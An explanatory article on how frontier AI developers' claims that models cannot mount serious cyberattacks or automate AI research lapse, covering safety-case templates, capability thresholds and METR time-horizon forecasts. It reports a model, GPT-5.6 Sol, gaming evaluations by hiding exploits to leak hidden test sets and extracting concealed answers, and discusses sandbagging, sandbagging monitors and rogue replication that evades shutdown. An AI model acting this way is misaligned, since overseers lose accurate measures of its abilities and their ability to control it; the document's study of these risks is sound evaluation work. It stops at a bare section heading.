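# When AI developers can no longer claim their models are incapable of serious cyberattacks or of automating AI research

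## What an inability claim says and when it lapses

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, need a reason to think that a new model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe. For several years, the usual reason was that the model was too weak to break into a well-defended network or do the work of the researchers who had built it, so it could not do severe harm by either route. An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause a specified severe harm.

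As models improve, inability arguments lapse, meaning that nobody can support them any longer. Researchers, forecasters and the developers themselves have tried to date this lapse in two domains: offensive cyber operations and AI research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI research and development with little or no human labour. OpenAI gave up the cyber claim for its strongest model in 2026, while the leading developers still made the AI research claim that autumn. Interpreting such dates requires knowing what the developer was claiming and how the claim can fail.

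### Safety cases and where inability fits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI models and cyber attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests models.

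*Safety cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do something harmful even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do it given the safeguards in place. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the system could do it but argues that it will consistently behave well. Deference arguments are for AI systems much stronger than today's, and in them people rely on the verdict of AI advisers whose credibility they have already established.

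Inability is the simplest of these to argue, because the developer needs no theory of what the model is inclined to do and no proof that its filters will hold against a determined attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, says that until then its models' own limitations had given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) turns the argument into a standing rule. If an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the listed capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable, because the model should not be able to contribute much to the harm.

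The companies are less formal about this than the academic templates suggest. Google reserves the term "safety case" for models that have already reached a critical level, when it can no longer claim inability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as something the company is building towards. In the meantime, OpenAI's framework calls for a report of test results, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reads before it reaches a "holistic judgment".

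Developers still need inability claims after the main inability argument has lapsed. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, an article accompanying its template, the AI Security Institute points out that a case built on safeguards against misuse must still include a claim that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

### The cyber template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues lay out the case as a tree. The top claim in the cyber part is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one is specific enough to check against evidence.

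The first split is between conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already see, and novel ones. Novel attacks are hard to test for because nobody knows what they would look like. For these, the developer has to promise instead to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. This branch is therefore not really an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues say it could fail because harm may occur before monitoring detects it, or because a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product.

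For conventional attacks the argument runs through four steps:

1. A risk model, which names a threat actor, a method of harm and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.
2. A proxy task, something concrete that evaluators can run, on which performance tracks the capability that the risk model describes.
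3. An evaluation setting, which fixes whether the model works alone, works with a human overseer, or assists human volunteers in an experiment.
4. A result, which the developer compares with a threshold fixed in terms of what human attackers can do.

The template's worked branch starts with a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has little knowledge of security, at most $1,000 and several weeks. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. The developer has to show that the model does not provide uplift, meaning that it cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

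The proxies are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Each task is a self-contained hacking exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string. The discovery tasks range from locating a known flaw using a short description, to finding flaws that existing scanning tools can detect, to finding complex new ones. Before testing the model, evaluators need to know how both kinds of people score with only an internet search to help them. In the template's example, the model then attempts the tasks under automated grading, and a person can re-prompt it, adjust its tools or give it guidance.

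Suppose, for illustration, that unaided analysts solve 10 of the 50 discovery tasks, apprentices solve 25, and the model with its overseer solves 14. The model has not beaten the apprentice baseline. If the exploitation tasks give the same result, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern, repeats the comparison for the other risk models, adds the monitoring promises for novel attacks, and returns to the top of the tree.

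The weak step in the argument is going from a score of 14 out of 50 to a claim about power stations. A failed test shows safety only if any model able to give real help against infrastructure would also have beaten the baseline on the exercises. Beating the baseline must therefore be necessary for the harm, but it doesn't have to be sufficient. It usually isn't, because a live network has defenders, alarms and no hidden string that confirms success. A low score can therefore rule out the capability, in the sense of showing with a margin for error that the model is below the threshold. A high score only removes the developer's reason for saying that the model lacks the capability, without showing that the model has it.

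Low scores don't always justify an inability claim. Evaluators may feel commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model is bad at. Skills may combine in a real attack in ways that separate exercises miss. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.

An inability claim also depends on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. If evaluators try less hard than an attacker would, the score will be too low. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining their methods until the gains tail off, but concede that a state with a private database of vulnerabilities might still do better. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in the test. Goemans and colleagues judged the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of this, but those models are now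 two years old.

The standard remedy is to set the threshold low enough that no great damage follows if a model proves somewhat more capable in the real world than in tests. This is sensible, but it also makes the inability argument lapse sooner.

Another limitation is that every claim in the tree is treated as simply true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

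### Two ways a claim lapses

An inability claim can lapse because the model has acquired the capability, or because tests can no longer rule the capability out, whether or not the model has it.

It helps to squash capability onto a single scale, which is a simplification. Let *T* be the threshold, *c* the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model, and *s* the level that the evaluators managed to draw out. Since evaluators can miss things, the developer needs a margin *m* to cover the gap between *s* and *c*. The developer can rule the capability out only while

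*s* + *m* < *T*.

The model has the capability once *c* ≥ *T*. If the margin is large enough that *c* never exceeds *s* + *m*, then *s* + *m* reaches *T* no later than *c* does. The developer therefore loses the ability to rule out the capability before the model has it, or at the latest at the same moment. Suppose the developer wants a fourfold margin on a measure of ability that doubles every four months (these figures are also invented). Fourfold is two doublings, so the claim lapses up to eight months before the model has the capability.

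If the margin is too small, the model crosses the capability threshold while the developer is still certifying that it hasn't. Outsiders may learn of this only from a better-run test or an incident.

A test that is too easy produces the same kind of lapse on its own. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test suite, the suite is saturated and no longer gives an upper bound on the model's ability, even if that ability is still far below *T*. The developer can sometimes restore the inability claim by building harder tests, but not if the model has the capability.

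The AI Security Institute also says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach a threshold, because doubts about whether the tests are realistic, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging all matter more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a similar progression for the risk that a misaligned model sabotages its own developer. The safety argument may at first rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to need monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the model's inclinations.

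The claim can lapse even if the model has not changed. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, since tools and techniques keep improving after release. In the notation above, *c* rises while the model's weights and the old test result *s* stay fixed, so a margin *m* that was once wide enough may no longer cover the gap. This matters most for models whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall them.

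OpenAI went through both stages with one model, Astra. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had cyber capabilities at the company's highest level. Treating a model as having reached a threshold because the developer cannot rule it out is a precautionary determination. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. It attributed the change to further evidence and evaluations, so the time between the two statements is little evidence of how fast the model was improving.

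A forecast has to specify which of these events it dates. Someone who extrapolates a trend in ability until it meets *T* is predicting when models will have the capability, while someone who asks when the current tests will saturate is predicting when developers will no longer be able to rule it out. If a question resolves on a company's announcement, forecasters are predicting a decision, which also depends on the company's caution and on how hard it looked for the capability. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the models and still give dates many months apart because one means the first event and the other the second. The earlier date matters more to anyone who has to get safeguards ready.

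### Where the developers put their thresholds

*T* has no natural value. Each developer writes its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards, and their wording determines what an inability claim means. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The shared word "critical" is misleading because Google has a single critical level for cyber, while OpenAI has a High level below its Critical one. In the table, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.

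| Developer and level | Definition, in brief | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | With tools and no human intervention, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems; or, given only a high-level goal, devises and executes novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | What the model can do |
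| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Has an impact equal to giving each OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Effect on researchers' work |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research: either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | First test: what the model can do. Second test: pace of research |
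| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, relative to a world without generative AI | Effect on harm in the world |
| Google, machine-learning research, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has sped up AI development so much that progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Pace of research |
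| Google, machine-learning research, automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | What the model can do |
| Google, alert thresholds | Points set marginally below the critical levels, to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment | Early warning |
| Anthropic, automated research, applied to AI | Either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation | First test: what the model can do. Second test: pace of research |

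The four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so the company appears to have no formal cyber threshold. Anyone forecasting when Anthropic's claim of cyber inability lapses therefore has to choose one.

OpenAI's cyber levels describe things a model does, so an evaluator can at least try to test for them. Google's cyber level is based on expected harm, which depends on the number of attackers and the quality of defences as well as on the model. The same model could therefore be above the level in one year and below it in another.

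The AI research thresholds are based on both a model's ability and the pace of AI progress. A laboratory can test in advance whether a model can replace a research team, but it can observe a change in pace only once the change has begun. This is why OpenAI labels its superhuman-researcher test a leading indicator and its speed test a lagging one. A developer that says it is below a pace threshold is therefore describing its own recent progress. Google's acceleration level also requires that people have used the model to speed up AI development, so an unused model could not reach it, however capable.

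A test based on the pace of progress also needs a baseline and a cause, and Anthropic's second test is the most explicit on both. It compares progress with the rate Anthropic would have expected, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research input does not necessarily yield twice the progress. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so this test lags slightly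 less than OpenAI's.

Google's alert thresholds mark a third date, before both kinds of lapse. If a model reaches an alert threshold but its capabilities still look distant from the critical level, Google's response may include updating the threshold. Google also defines one of its lower, "tracked" levels partly by what it can't rule out. That level applies to a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

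All of these definitions are provisional. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI research among recent changes to its policy. Anthropic is considering another revision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story about the company's share-offering documents. Forecasts should specify which version of a threshold they use, because a developer can change when an inability claim lapses by editing the definition.

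## Dates drawn from the length of tasks AI agents complete

Many forecasts of when developers can no longer claim inability start from a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizons of frontier models have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so forecasters can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a task length that seems dangerous.

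METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity, so its headline figure doesn't measure hacking or AI research specifically. METR has used the figure mainly for claims about automating AI research, and other evaluators have measured separate time horizons for cyberattacks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. For example, The Decoder reports that training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes and training a robust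 image model takes about four hours.

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, a step called elicitation. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main suite, and human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

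These runs produce a scatter of success rates against task lengths, to which METR fits a logistic curve. The fit assumes that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. One way to write such a curve is

*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L* / *H*₅₀)^*k*)

where *L* is the length of a task, *P* is the predicted chance of success, *k* sets how steeply success falls off, and *H*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. When *L* equals *H*₅₀, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (*L* / *H*₅₀)^*k* has to equal one quarter, so if *k* is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

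The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an agent usually finishes several times faster. The human times come from people new to the task, comparable to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the codebase would be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of what a professional does in two hours at work. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

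### From a trend to a date

If horizons double at a steady rate, the time until a claim fails is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*\* / *H*₀)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon of a model measured today, *H*\* is the horizon at which the inability claim fails, and *D* is the doubling time of the frontier horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings from *H*₀ to *H*\*, and *t* is counted from the measured model's release.

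METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. If the claim fails once a model's horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 13.9 (167 / 12), which is 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9).

The date now depends on *D*, which has several estimates. In its original paper, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019 and about four months for the most recent ones. With the enlarged suite, METR estimated 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. The AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the table uses each estimate for both horizons.

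| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% | 167 hours at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, enlarged suite, models since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| METR's original paper, recent models | about 4 months | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| AI Security Institute, METR's 80% horizons | 4.2 months | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| METR, enlarged suite, models since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | March 2028 |
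| METR's original paper, models since 2019 | about 7 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which adds two doublings (log₂ 4). But Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, which would add more than three doublings.

The dates for the 50% horizon span 15 months, although every row draws on METR's data. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

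*H*₀ is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the 167-hour horizon would be reached in October 2027 starting from the lower end and in July 2026 starting from the upper end. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound on its ability. David Rein of METR has stressed that the result is "extremely noisy". Much of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, and all the models face similar ones, so the errors partly cancel when METR compares models, and the trend across models is better known than the horizon of any one model.

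The formula also assumes that every doubling of the time horizon is an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by refitting the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for AIs as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through much of this range between GPT-4, at 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024, so a doubling time fitted across those years probably makes progress look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty, which gives some support to extrapolating from 12 hours, but nobody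 can check whether this pattern continues beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

### Choosing the horizon at which the claim fails

*H*\* is the least certain of the three inputs, because someone has to choose it. A working month is a round number, and no evidence ties it to automating a laboratory or attacking a power grid. Each halving of *H*\* brings the date forward by one doubling time. Two people who agree on all of METR's data but set *H*\* at 40 hours and 640 hours will therefore get dates four doubling times apart, or 16 months if each doubling takes four months.

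Choosing a success rate is also a judgement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar that does not address reliable performance at all. Reliability matters a great deal if the harm requires a model to work for weeks without supervision, as full automation of research would, but less if someone can try many times, notice which attempt worked and ignore the failures.

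The developer's safety margin makes the date earlier. A fourfold margin removes two doublings, which would cancel the two that an 80% reliability standard adds. A forecaster can get almost any date within a two-year range by choosing the standard and the margin, so a forecast that doesn't state both is hard to interpret.

This judgement came into dispute in November 2026, when Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR and based her argument on a METR assessment of Anthropic that she had not worked on. Around the same time, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long.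 If both are right, Anthropic's threshold corresponds to a horizon about two doublings below the 167 hours in the worked example.

### An inability claim with a period of validity

In November 2025, METR used a horizon forecast to support an inability argument in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. METR said its conclusion should hold for six months, and it is unusual for such a report to give a time period.

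METR had made a looser version of the claim in August 2025, when it concluded in its report on GPT-5 that further "incremental development" was unlikely to be dangerous. METR defined "incremental" as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 model to GPT-5. It later acknowledged that a forecast should avoid this kind of circularity, which comes close to predicting that models will stay safe as long as they don't get much better. It used calendar time in the new report.

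The claim covered two harms, which METR regards as precursors to AI systems taking control from people. The first is AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI assistance, or otherwise setting off a rapid "intelligence explosion". The second is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down.

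METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. Both were slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes, and in line with the existing trend. METR then worked out how far OpenAI might get in six months:

1. It resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each resample gave one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and one plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
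2. In each resample it projected the horizon forward at that growth rate. It started the projection 60 days before the actual date, in case OpenAI had had an equally capable model in internal use before the release.
3. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only one projection in 40 was higher.

METR's extrapolation gave a task length of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR said most other extrapolations from the same trend would stay below 20 hours, which it used as its upper bound. Reaching 13 hours 25 minutes from the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes takes 2.3 doublings. The 60-day allowance leaves about seven months for them, which implies a doubling time of a little over three months. METR called the extrapolation aggressive, but two months later its own estimate of the doubling time for all frontier models since 2024 was slightly shorter.

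METR then had to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be safe. Such a model would fail at least half the time on projects that take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it or keeping a language model running through hardware failures. If its 80% horizon was about a quarter as long, the model would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two projects of more than 20 hours, a stargazing program and a text adventure game, the model failed all five attempts at each.

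Part of the argument against a tenfold speed-up is that people would still have to review the AI's code. If reading, correcting and understanding it takes a tenth of the original working time, the work can't go more than 10 times faster, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought reviewing would take longer than this in at least some areas, so a speed-up above tenfold would require nearly full automation of engineering with minimal oversight. An agent that failed on a fifth of day-long tasks would need more than minimal oversight.

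METR also argued that benchmarks overstate what these agents can do in practice. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, when horizons were about an hour, a METR study of experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity gain from AI tools. METR therefore treated the benchmark horizon as a rough upper bound on agents' practical abilities. This makes it easier to support a claim that a model is incapable, but the evidence comes from weaker models.

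Much of the rest depended on information from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify and said it was assuming to be true. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

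The 97.5th percentile covers only uncertainty within the trend, not the chance that a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power will break it. METR said it could not rule out either. METR had also been making forward projections for only about eight months. On METR's task suite, an imaginary agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on every task would have scored about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR suspected were faulty, so a model at the forecast's upper bound would have been close to the limit of what METR could measure.

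### How the forecast turned out

The forecast was about OpenAI's models, and the ones OpenAI released stayed well below the forecast by METR's standard scoring. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, both had time horizons of roughly six to six and a half hours. GPT-5.4, which METR added in April, scored about 5.7 hours according to gentic.news, a news site relaying an observer's summary. After the May update, METR still listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, so the record has a gap near the end of the six months.

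Anthropic's models came much closer. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, two months before the date of the forecast. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

The task suite changed in January, so the comparison needs adjusting. On the new tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose by almost half, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only about a tenth. Scaling the forecast by these two ratios puts its upper bound for April between 15 and 20 hours on the new suite. Opus 4.6's central estimate is below this range. Mythos Preview's horizon could be above or below the upper bound, because the estimate of "at least 16 hours" gives no upper limit.

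METR's claim therefore held for the released OpenAI models it measured, but the bound was so high that staying under it only weakly confirms the method. Applying "six more months" to all frontier AI would have been risky, because the trend was fitted to OpenAI's models and OpenAI was about to fall behind on this measure.

The allowance for unreleased models makes the score even less certain. If OpenAI can use a model internally 60 days before releasing it, the April forecast also covers models released in June. METR's next horizon estimate for an OpenAI model came in late June and was far harder to interpret.

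### When the model cheats

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, on the enlarged suite and came back with three different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

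METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as set. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set, and on another task it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

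None of the three ways of handling cheating gives a usable number. Counting it as failure may make the result too low, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill the task was not meant to measure. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about where the curve crosses 50%. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so losing a few greatly affects the estimate.

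Dates calculated from these values vary just as widely. With a four-month doubling time and the same 167-hour *H*\*, the first value gives a lapse date of October 2027 and the second gives November 2026. The third implies that the model had already passed *H*\* when it was released.

Cheating had affected earlier results much less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed 385 runs, confirmed 14 cases of cheating and marked them as failures, which lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.4, counting cheating runs as successes would have raised the horizon from 5.7 hours to about 13. The ratio between the horizons with cheating counted as success and as failure rose from 1.4 to 2.3 to more than 20 in just over seven months. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so changing the wording might reduce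 the problem.

Even so, METR did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other frontier models. The conclusion may well be right, but the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had used the measurement to check whether the model was on trend, while here METR used the trend to decide which measurements were plausible. This method would have been poor at detecting a model that had departed from the trend.

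Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a worse problem for an inability claim because the low score it produces looks normal. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task, and said it had no great way to rule out sandbagging. It looked through 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible. An automated monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR (2025) had also found that when a model needed its written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice.

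METR's other reason for confidence was that the model was too unreliable to carry out sophisticated sabotage without leaving evidence. This argument also depends on the model's inability, so it gets weaker as horizons grow. By the time of the Sol report, METR was saying that it would worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour than Sol, whose cheating was conspicuous, because they might have learned to evade detection.

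### Whether the trend will continue

Growth should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update that put growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024. The analysis attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Spending on this can grow very fast while it is a small part of a developer's computing budget, but once it takes up a sizeable share, it can't grow much faster than the budget itself. If growth does slow, a doubling time fitted to the years since 2024 would give dates that are too early.

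A second objection is that horizons on METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample is very small and biased. METR's original paper had already listed several differences between its tasks and real work, including automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, and few penalties for mistakes. If the gap between METR's tasks and real work stayed constant, a forecaster could allow for it by raising *H*\*.

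Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is large and growing. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from general capability scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the projected dates by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied, which would mean that the assumed doubling time is also too short.

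OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task that agents could complete at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones. Naam's 80% figures are more relevant to a claim that depends on reliable unsupervised work.

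One reason to expect continued growth is that METR found an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR has seen no sign of the flattening that a logistic curve would require. However, the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, which weakens this evidence, and METR warns that small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where such a curve would level off. METR also looked beyond software, at nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and self-driving, and found rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling, although the horizons themselves differed widely.

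Growth could even speed up if AI is already helping to build its successors. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If the acceleration continued, *D* would shrink and the formula would give dates that are too late. The evidence is difficult for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

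METR's own evaluations now go beyond the January suite. In September 2026, METR (2026) asked directly whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

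On 20 November, METR updated its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

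These results give developers some support for the claim that their models cannot yet automate AI research, but they make it harder to predict when the claim will stop being true. METR has years of measurements for tasks that a program can score, but far fewer for tasks that require research judgement. If the models are still limited by their judgement, their time horizon on software tasks could pass any *H*\* a forecaster chose while the claim remained true. The claim could also become false without warning if judgement improved quickly.

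## Hacking tests and simulated networks

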